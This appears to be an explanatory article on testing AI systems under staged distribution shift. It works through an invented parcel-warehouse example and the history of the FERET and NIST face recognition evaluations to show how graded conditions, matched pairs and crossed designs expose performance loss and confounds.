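# Testing AI systems under distribution shift with staged, controlled changes of condition

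## What a staged shift test measures

A staged shift test measures how much worse an AI system performs when its operating conditions change. The tester measures the system under familiar conditions, then changes one named condition in known steps (such as the light in a room or the years since someone took a reference photograph) and records performance at each step. The method comes from evaluations of biometric systems, which recognise people by their faces, irises or fingerprints. Testers now also use it on language models, robots and vehicles.

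Such tests are needed because of how developers build most AI systems. They collect training data, which consists of inputs paired with the right answers, and adjust the system until its outputs match those answers. Then they check it on examples held back from the same collection. A good score shows that the system can handle more data of the same kind. Storkey (2009) points out in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* that textbook methods assume either that the data in use will match the training data or that a mismatch makes no difference.

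A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data used to build a system and the data it later receives. "Distribution" here means how often each kind of input occurs with each correct answer. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) define the shift as any case where the joint distribution P(x, y) of inputs x and answers y differs between training and testing. They recommend the name "dataset shift" and list half a dozen other names for it, so readers of the older literature have to check what each author means.

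### What can change in the data

In a parcel warehouse, a camera above the conveyor photographs the label on each parcel, and an AI system reads the routing code and outputs the depot the parcel should go to. (The warehouse and all its figures are invented.) The photograph is x and the depot is y. The developer trained the system on photographs from a brightly lit hall.

Suppose customers start sending smaller parcels with smaller labels. The mix of photographs changes, but the right answer for any given photograph stays the same. This is called covariate shift. P(x) changes, while P(y | x), the chance of each answer given the input, does not. Covariate shift does harm when a model is only approximately correct. A straight line fitted to curved data fits fairly well where most of the training points lie and poorly elsewhere, so it makes larger errors when the inputs move away from those points.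 A correct model needs no correction. In Storkey's example of predicting lung cancer from smoking habits, a public smoking ban may change how much other people smoke, but the risk for someone whose habits stay the same does not change.

A different change happens before Christmas, when one depot receives far more parcels than usual. P(y) changes, but P(x | y), how the labels for each depot look, does not. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call this prior probability shift. It can change a score even though the system handles every label as before. If the system reads 99% of the labels for Leeds and 90% of those for Hull, and the two depots get equal traffic, its accuracy is 94.5%. If Hull's share rises to 80%, accuracy drops to 91.8%.

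The company may also reassign its routing codes, so that a code that used to mean Leeds now means Hull. The photographs look the same, but the right answers have changed. This is concept shift, a change in the relation between input and answer. It is the hardest of these changes to deal with because the old training data contains no information about the new rule. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) states that no method can hold up against arbitrary changes in that relation.

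Darkening a warehouse is loosely a change in the inputs, but it does not quite fit the strict definition of covariate shift, because darkness alters how a label turns into a photograph. A grey smear that would mean a damaged label in good light may be an undamaged one in bad light, so even P(y | x) can change. Storkey calls such cases domain shift. He supposes an underlying thing x₀ (here the printed label), which determines the answer and which nobody observes directly. The system receives only x = f(x₀), and the shift is a change in f. One of his examples is a camera that moves from a well-lit to a badly lit place. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) calls the same thing acquisition shift, as when a hospital changes its scanner.

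This kind of shift is convenient to test because changing the light doesn't change the correct label, so the tester can use one answer key for the whole test. A staged test of concept shift would need a new answer key at every step.

### Conditions, levels and pairs

A *condition* is a circumstance of the input or setting that the tester can name and record. In the warehouse, the condition is light, which the tester measures with a meter in lux, the standard unit for light falling on a surface. A *level* is one step on the condition's scale. The tester might choose 400, 200, 100, 50 and 25 lux. The *baseline condition* is the level against which the tester measures every loss. It is usually close to the training data, so here it is 400 lux.

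Equal steps on the meter need not be equally difficult for the model. *SIMSHIFT* (2025), a benchmark for models that stand in for physical simulations, warns that differences in the input parameter alone can be a misleading measure of how hard a shift is for the model. Halving the light from 400 to 200 lux could leave the label reader's performance unchanged, while halving it from 50 to 25 could ruin it.

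To test the effect of light, a tester can photograph the same thousand labels at 400 lux and again at 50, with the same camera, distance and angle. Photographing a different thousand labels at each level would be simpler, but the two batches may differ in more than light. Using the same labels gives a *matched pair* for each one, meaning the same subject, object or task recorded at two levels with everything else held as constant as possible. This comes close to testing for what Castro and colleagues call a direct cause, which is something that changes the likelihood of an outcome when one forces it to a different value with "all else held constant".

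Matched pairs also show which cases account for the loss. Suppose the system reads 980 of the thousand labels at 400 lux and 930 at 50 lux. The pairs might break down into 925 labels it reads at both levels, 55 it reads only in the bright photographs, 5 it reads only in the dark ones and 15 it never reads. The net loss is 50 labels, and the tester can examine the 55 and perhaps find that most are thermal prints on brown card.

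A *confound* is a second change that accompanies the intended one and could explain the result. If the tester compares daytime photographs with evening ones instead of controlling the light with lamps, the evening photographs will be darker, but they may also show labels from a different mix of customers, who use worse printers. If accuracy drops, the tester can't tell how much of the drop is due to the lower light.

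But some things that change with the light are part of its effect rather than confounds. In the dark, many cameras keep the shutter open longer, which blurs labels on a moving belt. Darkness causes errors partly through this blur, which Castro and colleagues would call a mediator. If the camera in the real warehouse adjusts its shutter this way, the test should let it do so, because fixing the shutter speed would leave out the effect of the added blur.

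Staging a shift does not automatically remove confounds. Some lamps turn redder as they dim, so dimming them changes the color of the light as well as its brightness. In *INCONVENIENT* (2026), a benchmark that creates shifts by altering the statistical make-up of datasets, changing one coefficient could also alter the influence of other features, and the severity of the resulting shift became unpredictable.

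Where two conditions are likely to occur together, the tester needs a *crossed design*, which combines levels of both. Suppose the belt has a slow and a fast setting:

| | Slow belt | Fast belt |
|---|---|---|
| 400 lux | 98% | 95% |
| 50 lux | 93% | 70% |

Darkness alone lowers the score by 5 points and speed alone lowers it by 3. Together they lower it by 28, far more than the roughly 8 points that separate tests might suggest, because the long exposure and the fast belt make each other's effects worse. These numbers are invented, but *OOD-CV* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2021) reports the same sort of amplification for photographs of everyday objects.

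### Why one shifted test set is too little

A *degradation curve* plots performance against the level of one condition. Many evaluations skip the curve and use two test sets, one ordinary and one shifted. Here are two label readers that such an evaluation could not tell apart:

| Light (lux) | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 400 (baseline) | 98% | 98% |
| 200 | 97% | 80% |
| 100 | 96% | 68% |
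| 50 | 93% | 62% |
| 25 | 60% | 60% |

Plotted, with accuracy rounded to the nearest ten and an asterisk where the two coincide:

```
100% |   *      A      A
 90% |                        A
 80% |          B
 70% |                 B
 60% |                        B      *
     +------------------------------------
        400    200    100     50     25   lux
```

Systems A and B both score 98% at 400 lux and 60% at 25 lux, so a test at only those two levels shows the same 38-point loss for each. Testing the levels in between shows that A is nearly unaffected down to 50 lux and then drops sharply, while B loses almost half of the 38 points at the first step down. A is therefore a good product for a warehouse that never gets darker than 100 lux, while B is close to useless there.

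The manager also needs different precautions for each system. With A, a light meter and an alarm at 50 lux would prevent most of the trouble. B has no safe margin below the baseline, so the manager needs better lamps or a better system. A single test set at 100 lux would have shown a difference between the two systems but missed A's sharp drop in performance.

*INCONVENIENT* requires that the loss change in one direction as a severity setting rises, and that the range of settings cover a broad span of difficulty. If the loss rises and falls instead, something else may be changing along with the condition, the test may have too few examples at each level, or the system may really behave that way. Repeating the measurement with more matched pairs helps to distinguish these explanations.

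### Staged and found shifts

The light test is a *staged shift* because the tester deliberately produces or selects the shift and knows its condition and level. A *found shift* comes with data collected for other reasons, and many conditions may change at once. Many papers use "synthetic" and "natural" for roughly the same distinction. For example, *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) counts image sets with artificial corruptions at five levels of severity as synthetic. The terms don't match exactly, because dimming real lamps over real parcels is also staging, but the resulting photographs aren't synthetic.

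A tester can also stage a shift by selecting from existing data. In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) take recorded driving scenes, score each one on a chosen characteristic such as its relevance to safety, train on most of them and hold back the top 15% for the test. A uniform random split of the same scenes serves as the control. They argue that the induced shift is the only variation because the format and quality of the data are fixed. That seems too strong, since scenes that score high on relevance to safety may well differ in other ways, such as how crowded the road is. Zhao and colleagues selected by hand, searching the internet for pictures of objects with one unusual feature, such as an odd texture or bad weather, and discarding pictures that had several.

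The argument for found data is that they are closer to real use, since nobody had to guess which conditions matter or how they combine. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), who present ten datasets with such shifts in *WILDS*, acknowledge that isolated, artificial shifts allow clean experiments but object that they are often unlike the shifts a system meets in deployment. How well results on one kind of shift predict results on the other is an empirical question.

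When several conditions change at once, it is hard to tell which one affected a system's performance. In one of the WILDS datasets, the task is to find heads of wheat in photographs of fields, with training images from Europe and test images from North America. The wheat varieties, light and growing conditions all differ between the two. Hospital data can pose the same problem. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, the patients' ages and the share of malignant cases both differ from site to site. Collecting more data of the same sort does not necessarily separate the causes. According to *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), under the assumptions it adopts, data alone cannot distinguish a change in the inputs from a change in how common each answer is.

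Koh and colleagues raise a further difficulty that also applies to staged tests. Densely growing wheat is harder for any system to count, whatever its training, so part of a measured loss may come from harder material rather than from a mismatch with the training data. They separate the two by keeping the test data fixed and changing the training. In the warehouse, the developer would train a second copy of system A with dark photographs included. If the copy reads 85% of labels at 25 lux, where the original reads 60%, then 25 of the 38 lost points come from the mismatch, and more varied training can recover them. The copy loses the other 13 points too, probably because the dark photographs no longer hold enough detail. This method requires a good supply of dark photographs with known answers, which the developer often lacks.

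### Three questions, and the design each one needs

People run staged tests to learn where a system fails, which of two systems handles the changed conditions better, or how a system is likely to perform in use. One test rarely does all three well.

To find where a system fails, the tester needs to try many levels of one condition, continuing until the system fails and adding extra levels where performance changes steeply. Matched pairs matter most in this kind of test because the aim is to identify what caused the loss in performance. How often 25 lux occurs in a real warehouse doesn't matter for this purpose.

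A comparison of two systems must use the same pairs and levels for both, and must define "holds up" carefully. Navarro and colleagues observe that a weak system can lose little under a shift because its performance was already low. A hypothetical system C might read 62% of labels at 400 lux and 58% at 25 lux. It would lose 4 points where A loses 38, but it would still be worse than A at both levels. Navarro and colleagues report two figures that a purchaser of a label reader should want, one for how good a system is against a crude reference model and one for how well it keeps its own unshifted performance.

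To forecast performance in use, the tester also needs to know how often each light level occurs, which the test doesn't measure. If the warehouse spends 50% of its hours at 400 lux, 30% at 200, 15% at 100 and 5% at 50, and parcels arrive at a steady rate, the forecast for each system is the average of its accuracies weighted by those shares. That gives about 97% for A and 86% for B. This calculation assumes that labels at 50 lux are as easy to read on a working evening as in the test. They may be harder to read, because the evening also brings badly printed labels and perhaps a faster belt, both of which the tester deliberately kept out of the matched pairs. To account for these conditions, the tester needs either a crossed design that covers the combinations that occur in use or a sample of parcels from the working belt.

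## How biometric evaluations set the pattern

In the early 1990s, most papers on face recognition reported algorithms that recognised more than 95% of faces. But researchers usually tested on fewer than 50 people, and each group chose its own photographs and scoring method, so nobody could tell which algorithms were better or what made them fail. In 1993 the US Department of Defense started the Face Recognition Technology (FERET) program to collect a common database of faces and run independent tests on it. *The FERET Evaluation Methodology for Face-Recognition Algorithms* (Phillips, Moon and colleagues, 1998) describes the third of these tests, held in September 1996 with a second round in March 1997. This test is a good model for a staged shift test, partly because testers still run into the same confounds.

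### A score for every pair of images

A face recognition system compares a new sample, called a *probe*, with a *gallery* of stored samples of known people. FERET's main gallery held one frontal photograph of each of 1,196 people. In an *identification* task, the algorithm ranks the gallery by similarity to the probe, and the tester checks where the right person ranks. If the right person ranks first for 80 of 100 probes, the identification rate is 80%. The tester can also count the probes for which the right person ranks in the top five or top fifty, which is more useful for a detective who is willing to look through that many pictures.

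The organisers gave developers about a third of the database (503 of 1,564 sets of photographs) and *sequestered*, or withheld, the rest. A developer who has the test photographs can tune an algorithm to do well on those faces without improving it on faces in general. FERET's sequestering was only partial, because the test mixed released and unreleased photographs.

Each algorithm received a *target set* T of 3,323 images to treat as known and a *query set* Q of 3,816 images to treat as unknown. It had to output a similarity score for every pairing of a target image with a query image, more than 12 million in all. The organisers could then build a "virtual" gallery from any part of T and a virtual probe set from any part of Q, and calculate the identification rate from those images' scores without running the algorithm again. To study elapsed time, they picked out the probes taken at least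 a year after the gallery picture. To study gallery size, they could keep the same kind of probe and enlarge the gallery from 100 people to 200, 300 and so on.

This works only if the score for a pair of images doesn't depend on what else is in the gallery, so developers had to finish all training before the test began. The organisers also gave every image a random name and required the algorithms to treat each one as a different person. Otherwise an algorithm could have used the fact that two gallery images showed the same person.

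Testers of other systems can use the same arrangement if they can store an output for each item. If they also record the light, date and camera for each item, they can later sort the results by a condition nobody had considered at the time of the test.

### The three bears rule

Phillips and colleagues wanted a test that was neither too easy nor too hard, and called this the "three bears problem", after the Goldilocks story. If every algorithm scores close to 100%, developers are only tuning methods that already work, but if they all do badly, the scores don't show what any of them can do. The organisers therefore included several probe sets of different difficulty.

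*Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002* (Phillips, Grother and colleagues, 2003) later split the rule into two requirements. Scores should differ between experiments, so readers can see which problems developers have solved and which remain open. Scores should also differ between algorithms within each experiment, or the test can't show which algorithm is better. A tester can check both on a set of degradation curves, which should drop somewhere between the baseline and the last level and shouldn't all lie on top of each other.

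The rule works better for comparing systems than for forecasting their performance in use, because the levels at which they differ most may not be common in practice.

It also means that a test has to get harder as the systems improve, which makes progress difficult to judge from the scores. The best fully automatic algorithm identified 78% of same-day probes in August 1994, 93% in March 1995, 87% in September 1996 and 95% in March 1997. Over the same period the gallery grew from 317 people to 831 and then to 1,196. In September 1996 the organisers dealt with this by testing two algorithms from the Media Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on the same images, its March 1995 entry and a newer one.

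They used a similar method to find out how much of the error came from locating the face. In one version of the test, the algorithm received the eye positions in each picture, and in the other it had to find the face itself. Everything else was the same, so the difference between the two scores was due to locating the face.

### The four probe sets and their results

At each session the photographer took two frontal pictures of a person and asked for a different expression in the second. For some people the photographer added a third frontal picture with another camera and other lighting. Some people came back on a later date. From these pictures the organisers made four probe sets:

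- 1,195 probes from the same day as the gallery picture, with another expression (FERET's name for this set is "FB")
- 194 probes from the same day, with another camera and other lighting ("fc")
- 722 probes from another day ("duplicate I")
- 234 probes from at least a year later ("duplicate II")

The 722 probes include the year-later ones. Half of the 722 were taken within 72 days of the gallery picture, so "another day" usually means a gap of weeks or a few months.

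Changing the expression did little harm, with 95% of faces still identified in March 1997. When the probe images were taken on another day, the University of Southern California's algorithm identified only 57 to 58%, about the same as two years earlier on a smaller test. Probes taken a year after the original images were the hardest to identify.

Besides identification, people use face recognition for *verification*, in which someone claims to be a particular person in the gallery, as a traveller does at a passport gate. The system accepts the claim if the similarity between the probe and that person's stored picture reaches a threshold set by the operator. The *verification rate* is the share of genuine claims that the system accepts, and the *false accept rate* is the share of false claims that it accepts. Lowering the threshold raises both. A system that accepts everybody has a verification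 rate of 100%, so the verification rate is meaningless without the false accept rate. In the 2002 vendor test, the two best products each had a verification rate of 82% at a false accept rate of 0.1%, 90% at 1% and 96% at 10%.

Rizvi, Phillips and Moon (1998), in *The FERET Verification Testing Protocol for Face Recognition Algorithms*, evaluated ten of the FERET algorithms on this task, using scores the algorithms had already produced. They report the *equal error rate*, which is the error at the threshold where the system rejects genuine claims at the same rate as it accepts false ones.

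| Probe set | Average equal error rate | Best algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Same day, other expression | 4% | 1% |
| Same day, other camera and lighting | 16% | 6% |
| Another day | 19% | 12% |
| At least a year later | 23% | 14% |

On these averages, a change of day was harder than a change of lighting. For identification, the algorithms on average did worse on the lighting probes than on the other-day probes, but the best algorithm on the lighting probes did much better than the best on the other-day probes. So which change lowers performance more depends on the task and on whether one looks at typical algorithms or the best one.

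Which algorithm performs best also depends on the task. In identification, MIT's newer algorithm was the best of those tested in September 1996 and clearly better than its predecessor. In verification, both MIT algorithms had an equal error rate of 20% on the other-day probes. On the lighting probes, the newer one had an error of 26%, against 11% for Michigan State University's algorithm, which did worse than MIT's on the year-later probes. A buyer who needed verification for a door lock but read only the identification results could easily have picked the wrong algorithm.

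### What else changed in FERET

The 194 lighting probes were taken with a different camera as well as under different lighting, so their scores reflect the combined effect of both changes and can't be used to separate them. One more picture, taken with the original camera under the new lights, would have made that possible.

The other-day probes have a less obvious confound. The organisers tried to keep the same physical set-up, but the photographers had to take it apart and reassemble it for each of the 15 sessions. The lamps ended up in slightly different places, and pictures of the same subject from different sessions differ in face size, pose, expression and lighting as well as in the subject's age.

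Performance on other-day probes fell between the FERET tests of August 1994 and March 1995. The organisers, Phillips, Wechsler and colleagues (1998), report in *The FERET database and evaluation procedure for face-recognition algorithms* that the number of such probes had risen from 60 to 463 and the number of sessions from 5 to 11. They judged that the extra variation in lighting, from moving and reassembling the equipment, added more to the difficulty of the test than the time between pictures did.

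The September 1996 results contain some evidence on the same point. The organisers divided people into separate galleries of about 200, in the order in which the photographers had taken the pictures, and scored the other-day probes against each gallery. Here are the five galleries that had such probes, arranged by the average gap between the two pictures:

| Gallery | Average gap (months) | Probes | Identified, average of ten algorithms |
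|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.45 | 44 | 68.7% |
| 2 | 3.56 | 64 | 62.0% |
| 3 | 5.40 | 194 | 64.5% |
| 1 | 9.87 | 143 | 23.8% |
| 4 | 10.70 | 277 | 52.3% |

Longer gaps do go with lower scores. But galleries 1 and 4 have almost the same average gap, and the algorithms identified more than twice as many of the probes in gallery 4. With this many probes, that difference is probably too large to be chance. Gallery 1 holds the earliest pictures, so something about the first sessions or the people who came to them may have made the pictures harder to match. Someone who had tested only on gallery 1 would have greatly overestimated the effect of a ten-month gap.

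The ranking of the algorithms also changed from gallery to gallery. The University of Maryland's September 1996 algorithm ranked third on one gallery and ninth on others. Even with same-day probes, where the pictures differ only slightly, it ranked anywhere from fourth to tenth. A small difference between two systems on a single gallery is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

The four probe sets also differ in which people they show. Nearly everyone in the gallery has a same-day probe, but only a minority have a lighting probe or a year-later probe. If the people who came back have faces that are hard to recognise, part of the drop from 95% to 58% would not be caused by the change of day. A tester can check this with the table of scores by restricting the same-day probes to people who also have a probe from another day, so that the comparison uses matched pairs.

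A training disc for researchers contains 270 of the same-day probes and 184 of the other-day probes, but none of the lighting or year-later probes. If developers already had those images before the test, familiarity may also help explain why the same-day and other-day sets turned out to be easier.

FERET included some changes without these problems. For the first two tests, the organisers altered photographs by computer, shrinking 40 by 10%, 20% and 30%, and changing the illumination by 40% and 60% in 40. These changes set graded levels of a condition while keeping the person, pose and moment the same. But with only 40 images at each level, each image accounted for 2.5 percentage points of the score, so the results could only give a rough indication.

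### The vendor tests of 2000 and 2002

By 2000 companies were selling face recognition systems, and government agencies wanted to know how good they were. *Facial Recognition Vendor Test 2000* (Blackburn, Bone and Phillips, 2001) adopted FERET's method of comparing every image with every other, using 13,872 images and making more than 192 million comparisons. The test varied eight conditions: image compression, distance from the camera, expression, lighting, medium (film or digital), pose, resolution and elapsed time.

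The pose experiment came close to measuring a full degradation curve. The gallery held frontal pictures of 200 people, and the probes showed faces turned by 15, 25, 40 and 60 degrees, with 400 probes at each angle. To test the effect of elapsed time, the organisers reused FERET's other-day and year-later probes, so readers could compare the new products with the algorithms of 1996 on the same pictures. FERET and the 2000 test both found a large difference in performance between same-day and other-day pictures, but neither had enough probes to estimate how fast performance falls with time.

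Tests on stored photographs leave out the camera and lamps that come with a product, so the organisers added a small trial of access control with live people. Each vendor brought the equipment it would normally recommend, and the testers ran the trial once under overhead fluorescent light and again with extra light from behind. Blackburn and colleagues warned against using any of the results as a buyer's guide, and advised readers to rely only on the experiments with images most like their own.

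The Face Recognition Vendor Test of 2002 was much larger. Its organisers, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, tested products from ten companies. The main part used 121,589 photographs of 37,437 people who had applied for US visas in Mexico. A smaller part tested the effect of changes in lighting, using a gallery of 787 people photographed indoors under studio lamps.

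For the smaller part, the organisers compared that gallery with five probe sets. Two sets of 786 pictures each were taken within five minutes of the gallery picture, one under the same studio lamps and the other under overhead fluorescent light. The third set had 320 pictures taken in the studio on another day. The last two were taken outdoors, with 444 pictures from the same day and 145 from another day. The studio and outdoor sets form a crossed design, since each place occurs with and without a change of day.

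The change from studio lamps to fluorescent light made little difference to the best systems. Going outdoors made an enormous one. At a false accept rate of 1%, the best verification rate was 95% indoors and 54% outdoors on the same day. For the better systems, moving outdoors did far more harm than waiting for another day. (The 95% and the 54% are each the best result in their category, so they may belong to different products.)

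Phillips and colleagues call this "a 40% drop", which confuses percentage points with relative change. The rate fell by 41 percentage points, or 43% of the original 95%. The share of genuine users the system turned away rose about ninefold, from 5% to 46%. All three figures describe the same result, so a tester has to say which one they mean.

The organisers tested whether the drop was caused by matching outdoor probes against a gallery of indoor pictures. They built a gallery of outdoor pictures, matched outdoor probes against it, and got results about as poor as before. They concluded that the drop came mainly from the probes being taken outdoors, rather than from the mismatch with the gallery. The check changed the gallery but not the training, so it doesn't show whether the systems would have done better if their developers had trained them on outdoor faces.

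"Outdoors" is also a very coarse level. Sunlight comes from one direction and changes through the day, and the background varies, but the organisers report the outdoor result as a single category. Somebody planning to put a camera under a shop awning could not tell from this test whether to expect a result close to 95% or close to 54%.

### Elapsed time in the visa photographs

The visa photographs suited a study of elapsed time much better than FERET's did. Consular offices had used the same type of equipment throughout, with a plain background and the applicant facing the camera. For each person, the organisers put the earliest picture in the gallery and used the most recent picture and one from in between as probes. They sorted the probes into 19 intervals of 60 days, up to a little over three years, and compared the probes in each interval with the whole gallery.

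The top systems' identification rates fell roughly linearly, by about 5 percentage points a year. Verification rates fell more slowly. A passport gate performs verification, so the 5-point figure can't be used to predict what would happen there.

Nobody assigned the applicants to come back after two months or after three years, so the intervals contain different people and the comparison could be confounded. The systems recognised men more easily than women, so if more women had come back after long gaps, sex would have explained some of the apparent effect of time. The organisers repeated the analysis for men and women separately and found the same decline. Age could also be a confound, because the top three systems identified on average 62% of people aged 18 to 22 and 74% of those aged 38 to 42.

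For verification, the organisers set the threshold once, at the point where the false accept rate for the whole collection was 1%, and kept it there for every interval. They could instead have reset it at each interval to keep the false accept rate at 1%. A fixed threshold is closer to normal use, where an operator sets it and leaves it. But then both the verification rate and the false accept rate can change between intervals, and someone who reports only the verification rate may overlook a rise in the number of impostors who get through.

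### Keeping other differences out of the comparison

Identification gets harder as the gallery grows, even when nothing else changes, because a larger gallery contains more people who look like the one in the probe. The best system in 2002 identified 85% of people in a gallery of 800, 83% in one of 1,600 and 73% in the full gallery of 37,437. Comparing FERET's identification rates with those of 2002 therefore makes no sense. Verification avoids this problem because it compares a probe with only one stored picture. Phillips and colleagues used only verification to measure progress between 2000 and 2002 for this reason, and found that the error rate had roughly halved.

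With so many photographs, they could also measure how much scores vary between groups of people, which had changed FERET's rankings. They divided part of the collection into twelve galleries of 3,000 people each, with nobody in more than one, and repeated the verification test on every gallery. The spread of the twelve results indicates how much a score can change just because the system is tested on different people. If each level of a condition contains different people, a drop in score smaller than this spread gives the tester little reason to blame the condition.

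The two parts of the 2002 test used different photographs, which made their results hard to compare. The organisers therefore put 1,024 of the visa photographs into the smaller test. The systems performed about as well on them there as in the main test, so the results of the two parts could reasonably be compared. Anyone who spreads the levels of a condition over several collections or test days can easily take the same precaution by including some identical items each time and checking that their scores remain stable.

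### Walking and speech

The HumanID gait challenge applied the same approach to recognising people by how they walk. Researchers recorded 1,870 sequences of 122 people and set up twelve experiments around five conditions: the camera's viewing angle, the type of shoe, the walking surface, whether the person carried a briefcase, and elapsed time. They published a baseline algorithm with the recordings so that later researchers could measure improvements against it.

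NIST's catalogue entry for the *HumanID Gait Challenge Problem* reports identification rates from 78% in the easiest experiment to 3% in the hardest. All five conditions had statistically significant effects, and surface and elapsed time had the largest. At 3%, the test is too hard under the three bears rule, which says a test should be neither too easy nor too hard. Random guessing among 122 people would be right about 0.8% of the time, so there is little room to distinguish one poor algorithm from another.

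Most of these conditions have no natural scale. A tester can increase the viewing angle in steps of ten degrees, but types of shoe have no natural order, and a person either carries a briefcase or doesn't. The tester can still measure the loss in performance from each change, but can't interpolate between levels or estimate the result for a third type of shoe from the results for two others.

NIST has run speaker recognition evaluations since 1996, at first every year, to test whether a voice belongs to the expected person. Two important conditions are the handset, or the telephone a person speaks into, and the channel, or the line or network that carries the call. Changing either one alters the recording but not the speaker, much as FERET's second camera altered the picture of a face. The two are easy to confound because someone who picks up a different telephone may also be on a different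 line.

### From the vendor tests to continuous evaluation

The face recognition tests continued after 2002, and NIST now runs them as an ongoing program with periodic reports. It has expanded to cover faces in video, pictures that blend two people's faces, and differences in accuracy by age, sex and race.

The error rates from FERET and the early vendor tests, including the 5 points a year and the 41 points lost outdoors, come from an earlier generation of algorithms and don't describe current products. In Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018), Patrick Grother of NIST said that error rates had come down substantially since the agency's first report in 2000. Much of the improvement came from deep learning. A tester who needs such a figure for a current product has to measure it again.

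NIST usually worked with found data, but Route Fifty reports that it set up an experiment to study differences between demographic groups. In found data, a gap in accuracy between two groups could come from a difference in cameras.

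## Choosing the conditions and their levels

In FERET's lighting probes, the camera changed along with the lighting. A tester can prevent this kind of confound only while planning the test. The natural order is to write down the conditions of use, list what can vary, choose what to test, set the range and steps of each condition, and then decide which conditions to combine.

### From the intended use to a list of conditions

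A description of the parcel warehouse should give figures, because "normal warehouse lighting" is too vague to test. It might specify light between 50 and 400 lux, a belt speed of up to 2 metres per second and labels up to ten days old. It should also give the rough share of working hours at each light level and belt speed, because a forecast depends on those shares. Finally, it should name the cases the system doesn't have to handle, such as handwritten labels that go to a clerk.

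The tester can find out what can vary by tracing the image's path from the label to the computer. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) sort image degradations by where they arise in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*. Their categories are the environment, the sensor and lens, the camera's processing and compression, and data transfer. In the warehouse, examples might be dim lamps, a dusty lens, heavy compression and a loose cable.

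It helps to list the cause of a change, such as "belt speed", rather than its effect, such as "blur", because different causes can look alike. A blurred label may come from poor focus, the moving belt, or the camera's noise-reduction software. Focus blur depends on the distance to the label, while motion blur depends on belt speed and exposure time. Becker and colleagues point out that a system can cope with the standard computer-generated blur and still fail on the other kinds.

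The full list of conditions is usually too long to test, so those that occur often or would cause serious mistakes come first. A quick trial of each remaining condition at its worst plausible level can show which ones do no visible harm. But the trial changes only one condition at a time, so it may miss one that does harm only in combination with another. If there is a physical reason to expect two conditions to interact, as with light and belt speed, both should stay on the list.

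### How far the range should go

The range should cover everything in the description of use and extend somewhat beyond it. *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2023) shows that a narrower range can be misleading.

One study added random noise to the pixels of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, at ten strengths, which makes eleven levels with the clean digits. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, the standard deviation of the noise (its typical size) rose to 0.8 in steps of 0.08. Every level used the same 10,000 test digits, so any two levels give matched pairs of images. A second series, also with eleven levels, simulated increasingly dim light in small photographs of everyday objects and animals. Real photographs get grainier as well as darker in dim light, so the study changed brightness and grain together. This is realistic,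 but the results can't show which of the two changes hurt performance.

They trained networks on only the clean level and the mildest shifted one, using ordinary training and more than 20 methods that researchers had designed to help models cope with shifts. For each method they trained 20 models with different settings, picked the three that did best at level 4, and checked how those same models did at levels 5 and 6. Here are the results on the noisy digits for ordinary training and three of the special methods, with a small network and with ResNet-50, which has nearly 70 times as many parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training):

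| Training method | Small network, levels 4 / 5 / 6 | ResNet-50, levels 4 / 5 / 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.8% / 47.7% / 26.5% | 97.4% / 84.0% / 54.8% |
| CAD | 94.1% / 78.7% / 58.6% | 78.8% / 50.6% / 30.5% |
| Mixup | 93.2% / 84.1% / 69.2% | 85.4% / 49.2% / 26.6% |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.7% / 57.7% / 35.7% | 97.8% / 92.4% / 76.5% |

With ordinary training, the small network lost 30 points from level 4 to level 5. By level 6 it scored 26.5%, compared with about 10% for guessing.

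Some of this drop is expected, because level 5 is harder for every model. More importantly, the differences between methods change with the level. With the small network, CAD was slightly ahead of Mixup at level 4 but more than 10 points behind at level 6. With ResNet-50, ordinary training and spectral decoupling were practically tied at level 4 and 22 points apart at level 6, though the exact size of that gap is uncertain because the ordinary models varied widely at level 6. A tester who had stopped at level 4 would have called the two methods equally good. On the dim photographs, the models that did best at mild levels were also often clearly worse than others at severe levels.

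To find out why, Li and colleagues mapped which parts of the picture most influenced two of the models. The one trained in the ordinary way relied on small local details, which predict the digit very well until noise destroys them. The CAD model relied more on the overall shape. Both kinds of feature work when the noise is mild, so a test with only mild noise can't distinguish the models.

Testing only the most severe level isn't safe either. In another experiment, they trained models on clean pictures plus one severe level and tested them on the levels in between. Training on severe noise also helped with mild noise. But when they rotated digits by up to 80 degrees, a model trained on the largest rotation could do worse on the smallest rotations than one that had never seen a rotated digit. Training on the darkest photographs reduced accuracy at milder levels, and even in normal light.

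The networks in these experiments are tiny by current standards, with at most 25 million parameters, and they learned only from digits or small photographs. The experiments show that sudden drops happen, but not whether or where a model trained on a huge and varied collection would drop. The differences at severe levels shrank with larger networks but didn't disappear.

Li and colleagues also tested CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on a very large collection of captioned pictures, by fitting a simple classifier to its output. On clean digits, it did as well as networks trained from scratch. At the first noise level, one version of CLIP dropped over 40 points more than they did. On rotated digits, it was only slightly worse at mild and moderate levels and much better at large rotations. They guess that this kind of noise is very rare in CLIP's training pictures, while rotation is more common.

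No one seems to have directly repeated the experiment on the large models of 2026. But Becker and colleagues mention that modern object detectors can stay fairly stable over the usual five levels of a degradation and get sharply worse beyond the fifth.

For the label reader, this suggests testing at 25 lux or lower even if the warehouse is never supposed to go below 50, because lamps fail and the manager would want to know if accuracy dropped sharply at 40 lux. In the noise series, an extra level would belong between 0.32 and 0.40, where accuracy falls steeply. Extra levels are of little use where every system is near its best score or near guessing, as the three bears rule implies.

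### Lux, distance between pictures, and "severity 3"

If a condition has a physical unit, such as lux, the tester should state its levels in that unit. Another laboratory can reproduce 50 lux, and the warehouse manager can measure it on site. But physical units don't allow comparisons between conditions, since nobody can say whether lowering the light to 50 lux is a bigger change than setting the belt speed to 2 metres per second.

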